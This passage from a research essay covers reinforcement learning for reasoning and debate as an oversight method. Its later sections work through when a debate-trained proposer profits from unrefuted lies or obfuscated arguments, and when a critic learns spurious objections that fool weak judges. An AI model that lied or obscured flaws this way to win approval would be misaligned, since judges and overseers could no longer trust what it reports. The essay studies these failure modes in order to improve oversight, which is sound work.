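GRPO therefore encourages a step when it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and four of the six failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 4/6, which is negative, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes, including the one with the shortcut. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did. GRPO's correction works only on average over many groups, because a single success that contains a faulty step still gets the strong push described earlier.

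The main result from the small model also held for a pretrained language model. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

### Curricula that borrow from a teacher

Ordinary competition mathematics has no rule for building a longer problem out of shorter ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead ordered problems by how hard the model itself found them. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and went through the same three stages three times:

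1. They sampled up to 256 responses to each training problem, and recorded how many it took to get a correct one.
2. They chose 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely solved or had just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on solutions to them written by a teacher model.
3. They ran GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward on a range of difficulties, usually wide enough to include problems the model sometimes solved.

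Pass@256, averaged over the five models and three mathematics tests, rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Counting each problem once per model, 538 test problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts before training, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The paper's totals imply that only 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, so sampling luck probably does not explain most of the gains. The counts for individual models are less reliable. For one model, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems before training, but its pass@256 figures imply only 53.

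This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. Each model saw 60 to 103 of them over the three rounds, which is very little fine-tuning data, but they targeted problems on which ordinary training gets little or no signal. Cai and colleagues report no run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

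Format may also have contributed. Before training, a model that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 series solved only 15% of the MATH500 problems on the first attempt, while an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen solved 50%. That is strangely low for a reasoning model and suggests that something in the test, perhaps a length limit, held it back. The curriculum also did worse than ordinary RLVR for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests at k = 256.

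*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares direct reinforcement learning with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, on a task like that of Yuan and colleagues, with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on composed examples brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning from there added about ten points. With functions that keep the string's length unchanged, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after the reinforcement learning that followed. On this task, most of the improvement came from the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning was useful only after them.

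### Where the method stops working

The successful experiments had some source of early reward. Yuan and colleagues taught the component functions first and used short problems that the model sometimes solved. Sun and colleagues used a graded reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones. Cai and colleagues used a teacher and ordered the training by difficulty. These methods help much less when the needed answer shares no parts with anything that earns reward.

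The clearest failure is in another family of Manufactoria problems, PREPEND, where the factory must add a given sequence, for example blue then red, to the front of the tape. A painter can add colours only at the end, so a correct factory needs a step that isn't needed for pattern matching. One solution is to paint a green marker at the end, followed by blue and red. The factory then moves the original colours one by one from the front of the tape to the back until the marker reaches the front, and removes the marker. This leaves blue, red and the original tape. With partial credit, the score rose a little and then stopped rising, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

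Training on an ordered set of tasks can also fail if the intermediate tasks are poorly chosen. Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with practice on simpler families, followed by one of two intermediate families that current models find about equally hard. Practice on matching longer patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, while practice on comparing binary numbers did not help, presumably because the methods have little in common. Designing a useful curriculum requires knowing which easier problems share parts with the hard one, which is difficult when nobody has the answer.

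The second part of DELTA tested how far skills transfer, using programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a moving or rotating polygon. Sun and colleagues trained the model on six basic kinds of scene, where it already had some successes, and then tested it on others.

| Test scenes | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, slightly harder | 50–75% |
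| Same kinds, medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | under 10% |
| Two kinds combined | 60–70% (near zero before) |
| Special starts that make the motion repeat exactly | near zero |

Sun and colleagues attribute the success on combined scenes to a programmer's ability to merge two pieces of simulation code. They attribute the failure in the last row to a missing idea, since the model would have to discover a hidden regularity in these cases. But small numerical errors could also explain the failure, because a sufficiently accurate simulation should reproduce a repeating motion without anyone noticing that it repeats.

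The results look worse for mathematics than for code. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, trained models on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on the trained skills often exceeded 69%, but it rarely carried over to problems that needed two of them together, and it stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in the training set, which is consistent with their own run on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%, though the starting accuracy was already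 well above zero.

Even when skills combine, some combinations are harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models as they learned Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models learned to use tree shapes they had not trained on. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and still had trouble with some deep, lopsided ones.

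### Is a combination of old skills a new skill?

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no sign of new reasoning patterns in their experiments. They used arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model could not rely on what it remembered. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end.

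Researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then trained it by reinforcement learning on longer problems. The model fine-tuned on both methods learned which one to use and reached at least 95%. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither made real progress on the type of problem its method did not suit, and neither discovered the other method. The runs were short, with groups of eight rollouts and a KL penalty, so a larger budget might have led to more discoveries. Still, undoing a sequence of operations is a fairly simple idea, and the forward-only model did not discover it even though it would have been rewarded for doing so.

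Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly chooses among patterns the model already has and makes it better at using them. They classify longer chains of familiar steps as an improvement of an existing pattern. On this view, neither the nested functions of Yuan and colleagues nor the shortcuts in the grammar, each of which replaces several familiar steps, count as a new kind of reasoning.

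Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that solve previously unsolvable problems "through systematic combination of existing capabilities", so for them a successful combination counts as new by definition. They support this definition with psychological research that describes people as acquiring skills by combining simpler ones until the combination becomes automatic. A person who knows the rules of algebra and then learns to solve quadratic equations has learned something in the ordinary sense. Abdulsalam and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this view, because they know that none of the combined steps was in the pretraining data.

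Much of this disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the claim that training only reweights texts is true almost by definition. In the experiments on grammar and factories, training produced whole answers that the starting model did not give within a realistic number of attempts, but mostly no new basic steps. Yue and colleagues made their claim about whole reasoning paths, so these experiments are counterexamples to it as a general rule, though not to their measurements in mathematics.

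The argument from 341 combines steps that the critic could practise on easier claims, though whether debate would supply such claims is a separate matter. But suppose the proposer retreats to claiming that only finitely many composite numbers pass the test. The critic can refute this by showing that whenever a composite number n passes, 2ⁿ − 1 is a larger composite number that also passes, so 341 leads to an endless sequence. Finding more exceptions would not refute the claim, however many the critic found. The proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic with remainders. A supporter of Yuan and colleagues could call it another combination of old skills, but practice in searching for counterexamples would not reward any part of it.

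## What changes when the thing to be found is a refutation?

The models in those experiments were solvers, which started from a question and had to get every step right. A critic starts from a finished argument and needs to find only one false step. A solver with a one-in-ten chance at each of six steps succeeds about once in a million attempts, as calculated earlier. A critic that guesses which of the six steps is false will be right one time in six. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that a random guess at the first wrong step in real solutions was right 18% of the time on school-level word problems and 9.5% of the time on competition problems, whose solutions have more steps.

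A refutation has to name the false step and show why it is false. Showing why may take only a second look at the step, or it may need an idea that appears nowhere in the argument.

### Some refutations are much rarer than others

Slips are the easiest errors to refute. If a proposer writes that 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 2 on division by 341, the critic can redo the division and find 1. Everything the critic needs is in the text, and a proof has a limited number of steps to check.

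Missing cases and unsupported inferences are harder, because the critic has to notice something that the text leaves out. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) describes two examples from olympiad problems. In one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 split an argument into cases and left one out. Human graders caught both errors, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps. A critic that notices such a gap must also show that the step fails in the missing case, or the proposer can reply that the case is routine.

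Counterexamples are usually harder still, because the critic has to construct something. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that meets a claim's conditions but makes its conclusion false. Only three numbers up to 1,000 are counterexamples to step 3 of the primality proof, so a number drawn at random from that range has a 0.3% chance of being one. A critic that tests a dozen random numbers has a 3.5% chance of finding one, if it makes no arithmetic mistakes. But if the counterexample were 4, the critic would find it almost at once. The difficulty depends on how rare counterexamples are and whether the critic has a good way to look for them.

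The hardest refutations need an idea that the argument does not suggest, such as moving from n to 2ⁿ − 1 to show that there are infinitely many exceptions. In the previous section's experiments, models that lacked such an idea did not discover it.

So a base model is most likely to sample a refutation that points out a slip, then one that points out a gap, then a counterexample, and least likely to sample an argument that needs a new idea. Familiarity can change this order. If the counterexample 341 appeared many times in its training data, a base model may produce it more readily than it finds a slip in a long calculation.

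The rules of the debate also affect whether refuting a step is enough. In the game Kenton and colleagues used for training, the judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct and does not grade the reasoning. A proof with a false step can still reach a true answer, so exposing the step doesn't show that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues note that the critic and the judge may then have to solve the problem themselves. The argument from 341 avoids this because it refutes both step 3 and the final answer.

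### How often models find the error

Several groups have measured how often models find the first error in a solution. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts graded all 1,860 steps, and 29 models then tried to grade them too. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 550 proofs, 267 of them with errors, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Srivatsa and colleagues used only wrong solutions and asked models for the first error.

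| Model looking for the error | Solutions it checked | Flawed solutions in which it named the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Olympiad problems, by 2025 frontier models | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | 52% |
| GPT-4o | Competition problems | 39% |
| GPT-4o | School-level word problems | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | Olympiad proofs, by GPT-4o | 68% |
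| GPT-5.4 | University proofs, by GPT-4o | 60% |

The GPT-4o figures are as published, and the others are calculated from published averages. For Llama 3.3 70B, for example, Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary mean (49.4%) and the harmonic mean (2.5%) of the model's accuracy on sound solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. The two accuracies must therefore be about 97.6% and 1.3%. The 1.3% must be the accuracy on flawed solutions, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak models approve almost everything. The same calculation gives 63% and 79% for GPT-5 but doesn't show which is which.

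None of these models is a base model, and a base model would probably do worse. The rows are not directly comparable, because stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. Every model that Pandit and colleagues examined on this question caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger models.

How well models check solutions also varies with the kind of error and the field of mathematics. Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a solution misread the question, models tended to place the mistake much later than it occurred, but they did not do this with calculation mistakes. GPT-5.4 correctly judged 92.5% of the abstract algebra proofs in the *FaithSieve* set, sound and flawed together, but only 50% of those in convex analysis.

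These figures measure refutations only approximately. A model can name the right step for a bad reason, which makes the rate too high. A model that names a later step may have found a real error there, but its answer is still scored as a failure.

Checking seems easier than solving, though by less than the headline numbers suggest. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models which solved 60–74% of coding and puzzle tasks judged whether an answer was correct with 76–91% accuracy. But a model that approved every one of its own answers would already be right 60–74% of the time. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, but a model that approved every step would score the same on both.

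Being able to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee finding the error in someone else's attempt. Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between the two abilities. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specially for mathematics, was good at solving problems but found the first error in only 22% of the competition solutions. Its score on school-level problems fell from 45% to 30% when it was given a correct reference solution. The other models did better with a reference, and most improved again when they first rewrote it to follow the student's own method. A critic that knows a correct proof may therefore still struggle to say where a different proof goes wrong.

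A critic can improve without training. Pandit and colleagues raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 by letting it reason for longer. (The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps.) Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a verdict on every step, instead of only the first error, raised its score for finding the first error from 52 to 63, but the same change made several weaker models worse.

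Wang and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to find errors in 200 short solutions to arithmetic, tracking and bracket-matching tasks. A single short attempt gave the right judgment 51.6% of the time, and a majority vote over 241 attempts did so 51.0% of the time. Voting is a poor test of what a critic can learn, because a refutation that turns up in 5% of attempts would lose the majority vote but still appear about 12 times in 241. But on 90 of the 200 solutions, all 241 judgments were identical. Where that judgment was wrong, the model's chance of giving the right one on any attempt was probably below about 1.2%.

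A critic's average refutation rate can therefore hide the errors that matter most in debate. Suppose a critic refutes two thirds of flawed proofs. If it has a two-thirds chance against each one, every flawed proof risks being refuted. But if it always refutes the same two thirds and never refutes the rest, the proposer can win every time with a proof from the remaining third, and training will reward it for doing so.

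In self-play, the critic may share the proposer's blind spots. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see.

### What an unrefuted lie earns

When a critic fails to refute a false claim, the proposer gets a reward for that claim, whereas a solver that fails gets no reward but does no other harm.

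Call any false answer a lie, whether or not the proposer has any sign that it is false. Let p be the probability that the critic refutes a given lie and a the probability that the judge credits the refutation. If the lie wins in every other case, it wins with probability

1 − pa.

Suppose that a = 0.8 and that honest answers win 90% of their debates. Lying then wins more often than honesty when 1 − 0.8p > 0.9, or p < 0.125. At p = 0.01, a lie wins 99.2% of the time. A p of 0.01 is not extreme, since Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed olympiad solutions.

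Training then moves both players in the wrong direction. The lie gets 0.092 more reward on average than the honest answer, so the proposer learns to give it more often. With the KL penalty described earlier and β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the lie against the honest answer by exp(0.092/0.05), or about 6.3. Without a penalty, the best policy always lies.

The critic meanwhile learns almost nothing. In 94% of groups of eight critiques of the lie, all eight lose, so GRPO makes no update. But in Kenton and colleagues' game, the reward is the average of several votes, so the eight critiques will seldom score the same. GRPO would then reinforce whichever losing critique came closest to persuading the judge, even if it is false.

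The threshold of 0.125 depends on the assumption that only a refutation can beat a lie. Honest answers lose 10% of their debates in this example, presumably because spurious critiques sometimes persuade the judge, and the same critiques might work against lies. Let b be the probability that a lie loses when the critic has no refutation. The lie then wins with probability

1 − pa − (1 − p)b,

and lying pays when p(a − b) is less than 0.1 − b. With b = 0 this gives the threshold of 0.125 again. With b = 0.05 the threshold falls to about 0.067. With b = 0.1, lies are as exposed to spurious critiques as honest answers are, and lying never pays.

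But at p = 0.01, honesty is then ahead by only 0.7 percentage points. If the true answer needs a long, difficult proof and the false one needs only four tidy lines, the proposer may produce the true answer too rarely for such a small advantage to matter.

The judge's part of the problem is a, the chance that the judge rejects a lie once it has been refuted. If a is below 0.1 and lies lose only to refutations, a debater still does better by lying, even against a critic that refutes every lie. Elasky and colleagues studied how judges use a critic's argument in debates without any training, pairing stronger debaters with weaker judges. They reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking. In three pairings, the judges had done so in at least 91% of the reviewed cases with a critic present, and debate improved their verdicts.

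Debate did not help in the other two pairings. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of cases when only the proposer spoke, but in only 16–31% when a critic joined. It then mostly summarized the critic's objection instead of testing it. A judge like this may accept a true refutation, but for reasons that would also lead it to accept a false one.

Where debate did help, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds changed few verdicts. A critic that misses the refutation in its opening is therefore unlikely to recover later, at least without training.

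### Why a winning lie may not last

When a lie wins nearly every debate, training makes the proposer tell it more often, so the critic gets more chances to refute it. Training also doesn't push the proposer to change the lie while it still wins, so the critic can keep attacking the same one. By contrast, a solver that keeps failing a problem usually doesn't see it more often in training.

The benefit depends on the number of attempts. The training run by Zhu and colleagues described earlier used 80 rollouts per prompt. If the proposer used the same false step on 50 different prompts, a critic with that budget would get 4,000 attempts at refuting it. The table gives the chance that the judge credits at least one refutation.

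| Chance of a refutation (p) | Chance that the judge credits it (a) | Lie wins | Credited at least once in 80 attempts | In 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 84% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 99.2% | 47% | almost certain |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 99.92% | 6% | 96% |
| 0.000001 | 0.8 | 99.9999% | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 8% | 98% |

The first credited refutation also stands out, because the critic's average reward against the lie is close to zero and a single win in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65. As refutations become more common, the lie's win rate falls, and once it drops below 90% the proposer does better with the honest answer. But in the last row, the lie still wins 90% of the time even if the critic learns to refute it every time, because the judge credits only one refutation in ten.

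The payoffs also give the proposer little incentive to find the most obscure lie it can. A lie that the critic refutes once in a hundred debates wins 99.2% of the time, only about 0.8 percentage points less often than one it refutes once in a million. The proposer will therefore tend to settle on lies that it produces easily, and the critic may be able to learn to refute many of these. Once it can, the proposer has to switch to others. If each new lie is only slightly harder to refute than the last, self-play gives the critic a curriculum of gradually increasing difficulty that nobody had to design.

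*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-play as a curriculum on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a small version of poker and a negotiation game. One language model played both sides. At three points in training, it won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its measured games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384.

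Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play keeps the challenge constant, while training against a fixed opponent teaches a model to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. The win rates alone do not establish this. Two copies of a model that learned nothing would also each win about half their games against each other, and a model's win rate against a fixed opponent would also rise if the model were simply getting better at the game.

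Better evidence comes from tests outside the games. Self-play on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training against fixed opponents gave smaller gains that levelled off. Some of the improvement may not be better reasoning. Before training, the base model won fewer games of noughts and crosses against a stronger Gemini model than a player making random moves did, which suggests it often failed to make sensible or even legal moves. A model that had already learned to reason, by distillation from DeepSeek's R1, gained only 1.4 points.

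SPIRAL supports the idea that a model can learn useful habits by playing against itself. One such habit, working through cases one by one, appeared in 72% of the game transcripts late in training and 71% of the mathematics solutions, as classified by a language model. A critic with this habit might be more likely to notice a missing case or to keep searching until it reaches 341.

But the games leave out the main difficulty of debate. Noughts and crosses has at most nine moves to choose from, so a model will soon sample a winning reply if one exists. The rules decide the winner, so no move can win by persuading a judge.

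Shared weights kept SPIRAL's players evenly matched because the two sides of each game demand similar skills. But in a debate where writing a false proof is easy and refuting it is hard, the same model can win 99% of its debates as proposer and 1% as critic.

In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues kept a separate average reward for each side of each game and subtracted it from that side's rewards. This would help in such a lopsided debate, because the critic's rare win against a strong lie would get nearly its full weight, however often the same model wins as proposer. When they used plain policy gradients without this step, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

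### Why the critic may stop looking

A critic can win without finding a refutation. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, critics could agree with the proposer, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers. A critic in a zero-sum debate can't win by agreeing, so when it misses the flaw it has to object to something else. Models can object even when there is no flaw. GPT-5.4 reported an error in 33 of the 153 sound olympiad proofs in the *FaithSieve* set, or 22%, and missed only 8 of the 197 flawed ones.

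Wang and colleagues reduced the false alarms to 14 by breaking each proof into smaller steps and checking some of them with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Missed errors stayed at 8. Their method used about 137 times as many tokens as a single judgment, so repeating it for every critique in training would take a lot of computation.

Suppose the critic already raises a spurious objection in 20% of its attempts, and the objection persuades the judge 30% of the time. The true refutation appears in only 0.1% of attempts (p = 0.001) but persuades the judge 80% of the time (a = 0.8). In the one-parameter model described earlier, if everything else earns nothing, the objection takes about 22 units of time to reach a probability of one half, and the refutation takes about 1,270. So the critic will almost certainly learn the objection first, although the refutation is far more persuasive.

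The objection then holds the refutation back, as the second-best action did in the earlier example with three actions. If the objection persuades the judge with probability s, the refutation can add only a − s to the critic's reward, and the time it needs to become common is about

1/(p × (a − s)).

With s = 0.3 this is about 2,000 units, and with s = 0.7 about 10,000. If s is at least as large as a, the refutation never takes over, because the critic gains nothing by switching. These estimates assume p stays at 0.001, but it may fall as the objection crowds out everything else the critic could write.

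Larger groups of rollouts do not solve this problem. Suppose a group of eight critiques contains one true refutation and seven spurious objections, and the refutation wins along with five of the objections. GRPO gives all six winners the same advantage, about 0.58, so it reinforces five spurious objections along with the refutation.

Spurious objections also weaken the pressure on the proposer to be honest. If they succeed equally often against lies and honest answers, honest answers win more often than lies by only p(a − s). With p = 0.001, a = 0.8 and s = 0.7, the difference is one hundredth of a percentage point. The proposer's rewards then contain almost no information about the truth, even though the critic wins most debates.

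The hopeful argument therefore holds only if pa is large enough for the number of attempts. If the critic makes N attempts to refute the same lie, it has about a 95% chance of at least one credited refutation when N × pa is 3. For a = 0.8 and 4,000 attempts, this requires p to be at least about 0.001. The judge must also credit true refutations clearly more often than spurious ones (a must be clearly larger than s), and often enough that lying does not increase reward. A slip or a missing case can meet these conditions if the judge checks the step that the critic names.

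The pessimistic argument holds when a is close to s, however large p is, because the judge then rewards a refutation barely more than an empty objection. Kenton and colleagues saw debate training produce spurious critiques. They also found that a critic could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge of its verdict, so a may be low even when the critic judges answers correctly.

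Between these cases, a is well above s but p is small. The outcome then depends on how long training continues and whether the critic keeps trying objections other than the one it makes most often. When p is around one in a million, even a perfect judge makes little difference, and the critic has to learn from debates about other claims how to find the refutation.

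## What does the theory of debate assume about finding refutations?

Irving and colleagues proved their 2018 result for debaters with unlimited computing power, which never miss a refutation. Later theorists have weakened that assumption, but their results still offer little help to a critic that would win with the argument from 341 if it didn't sample it only once in a million attempts. This is because the results either rely on something other than the critic to find the argument or prove only that a good strategy exists.

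### An oracle that returns the best reply

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times. In each round, both choose from a list of N possible texts, and a matrix A gives the reward for every pair of choices. If a text is n bits long, N is 2ⁿ, and n can be in the hundreds or thousands. A player's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by giving the best single text in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

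The usual algorithms keep a weight for each of the N texts, which is impossible here. Chen and colleagues instead give the player an oracle, a subroutine that searches the matrix. The pure oracle takes the opponent's past texts j₁, …, j_t and returns the text i with the largest total

S(i) = A(i, j₁) + … + A(i, j_t).

The smooth oracle returns the text with the largest S(i) + r(i), where r(i) is a random number drawn separately for each text.

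The noise matters because a player that always gives the best reply to past play is predictable. Suppose one player hides a coin in either hand and the other guesses which. If the guesser always names the hand that has held the coin most often, an opponent who keeps the same count can win every round by using the other hand. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no efficient algorithm with a pure oracle can guarantee a regret below the order of √N. Follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that calls the smooth oracle once per round, has a regret of order √(T ln N) after T rounds. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, √N is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ but ln N is only 693, so this algorithm's average regret per round falls to around 0.08 after 100,000 rounds.

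In these guarantees, a call to the oracle counts as one step of computation, and the oracle finds the refutation in that step. Chen and colleagues describe a simplified game, which they compare to debate, where a few texts win against anything and all others earn almost nothing. If ten of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts win, a player drawing at random needs about 10³⁰⁰ draws to hit one, while the oracle returns one in a single call. The theorem shows that the player will soon give winning texts nearly all the time, which is unsurprising because the oracle has already found them.

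### Could a reweighted base model serve as the oracle?

In principle it could. Suppose the random numbers r(i) follow a Gumbel distribution with scale β, a skewed bell curve that Chen and colleagues use in one of their algorithms. By a standard result, the smooth oracle then returns text i with probability proportional to exp(S(i)/β). When the reward is S, the best policy under a KL penalty, derived earlier, is proportional to π₀(i) × exp(S(i)/β), which differs only by the factor π₀(i), the text's probability under the starting model. Ideal reweighting is therefore a smooth oracle that adds β ln π₀(i) to each text's score before comparing the texts.

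For a refutation with a starting probability of one in a million and β = 0.05, this handicap is 0.05 × (−13.8), or −0.69. If the refutation always beats a lie and the critic's usual reply never does, it overcomes the handicap in one round. If its win rate is only 10 percentage points higher than the usual reply's, it needs about seven rounds.

Starting from a base model is much better than starting with all texts equally likely. Over T rounds, a standard algorithm that reweights texts exponentially, with a well-chosen learning rate, has a regret of at most √(T ln(1/π₀(i))/2) against a text i with initial probability π₀(i). After 1,000 rounds, this bound is 83 for a refutation that starts at one in a million, compared with 589 if all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts start out equally likely. In theory, then, a base model that gives the argument from 341 only a tiny probability is an excellent starting point.

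But this requires reweighting every text, including texts that never appear in a rollout. In practice, one could instead select the best critique from a pool of N samples, which would almost always lack a one-in-a-million refutation. Adding noise to the scores changes which critique wins but cannot add a critique to the pool. If the pool stays the same, the guarantee holds only against the best critique in it, so play approaches the equilibrium of a smaller game in which the critic cannot cite 341. The false proof about primes may well be the proposer's best choice in that game. Shared weights can bring new critiques into the pool during training, but the theorems do not cover how this happens.

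Chen and colleagues also tested noise in debates between copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without any training. One copy defended the correct answer to a question about a long passage and another defended a tempting wrong one, while a judge that could not see the passage questioned them for up to five rounds. To imitate the smooth oracle, they added random noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, and sampled the debaters' replies at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always taking the most likely token. On 100 questions, the judge chose the correct answer more often with both changes than without them (p = 0.045, one-sided). They compared three noisy versions with the same control, so one result at that significance level is weak evidence. The experiment also didn't test how well the debaters searched for arguments, because nobody checked whether a debater had missed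 a better reply.

### A critic that only has to doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic can win without a refutation. The change addresses obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters can tell that something is wrong but neither can find the error.

Their example also concerns primes. One can show that 341 is not prime without knowing a factor, because 3³⁴⁰ leaves remainder 56 when divided by 341, and by Fermat's little theorem it would leave 1 if 341 were prime. A similar test works quickly on the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the two factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of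 these assertions is false, but almost every one it could pick is true, and no realistic number of samples would help it find a false one.

In the new protocol, a prover takes the proposer's part and an estimator takes the critic's.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover declares this probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
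3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. If the new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If they contradict it in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats on it. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The prover earns only a small initial reward for agreement unless it points to a particular mistake in the estimator's numbers. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, whereas in ordinary debate a lie that nobody can refute wins.

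Suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges, only one of which contains a factor, and neither player can tell which. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance. The range the prover picks probably contains no factor, in which case the estimator's number is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that range into ten more, the error is about 0.01, so the prover has almost nothing to win.

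In the proof about primes, an estimator can give step 3 a low probability just because it contains the words "standard converse", without ever producing the counterexample 341. The estimator's moves are lists of numbers, so even a model that overrates step 3 will sample a lower rating sooner or later, and training can reinforce it. Finding that lower rating is far easier than finding a counterexample. But low ratings also earn reward against some true arguments, which is why the theorem needs further conditions.

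### What the protocol requires, and what it leaves to training

An honest prover must be able to carry out a single strategy that answers every subclaim correctly on nearly all questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement provability.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. A revision of July 2026 corrected both.)

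If two thirds of published studies support a certain drug, overturning the claim that most do requires flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies. If a random quarter of them are always flawed together, each is flawed with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A proof in which all q steps must be right is much less stable. If only one step is ever wrong at a time, each step can be wrong with probability ε while the proof fails with probability qε, so ρ is q.

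Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs around ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates if ρ is 4. If an argument fails whenever any of its parts fails, ρ is 10 and training needs a million debates, no better than picking subclaims at random. They suggest that debaters might have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use this protocol only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

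An honest prover with only unstable arguments for a true answer gets little reward, because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false arguments of the same form. Whether or not the arguments are stable, for any prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low when its answers are often wrong.

The theorem also limits how much computation this estimator needs, since an unlimited one would repeat the assumption of 2018. Up to a constant factor, the limit is

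q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

steps, any of which may call the prover, where n is the length of the question and η is the extra reward that a dishonest prover may still collect. With ten subclaims per round, q × 2^(3q) alone is about 11 billion. With three subclaims, ρ = 2, six rounds and a guarantee that the prover is right more than 75% of the time, the limit is still around 360 billion steps per bit of the question. A trained estimator might need far fewer, because this is an upper bound from a proof.

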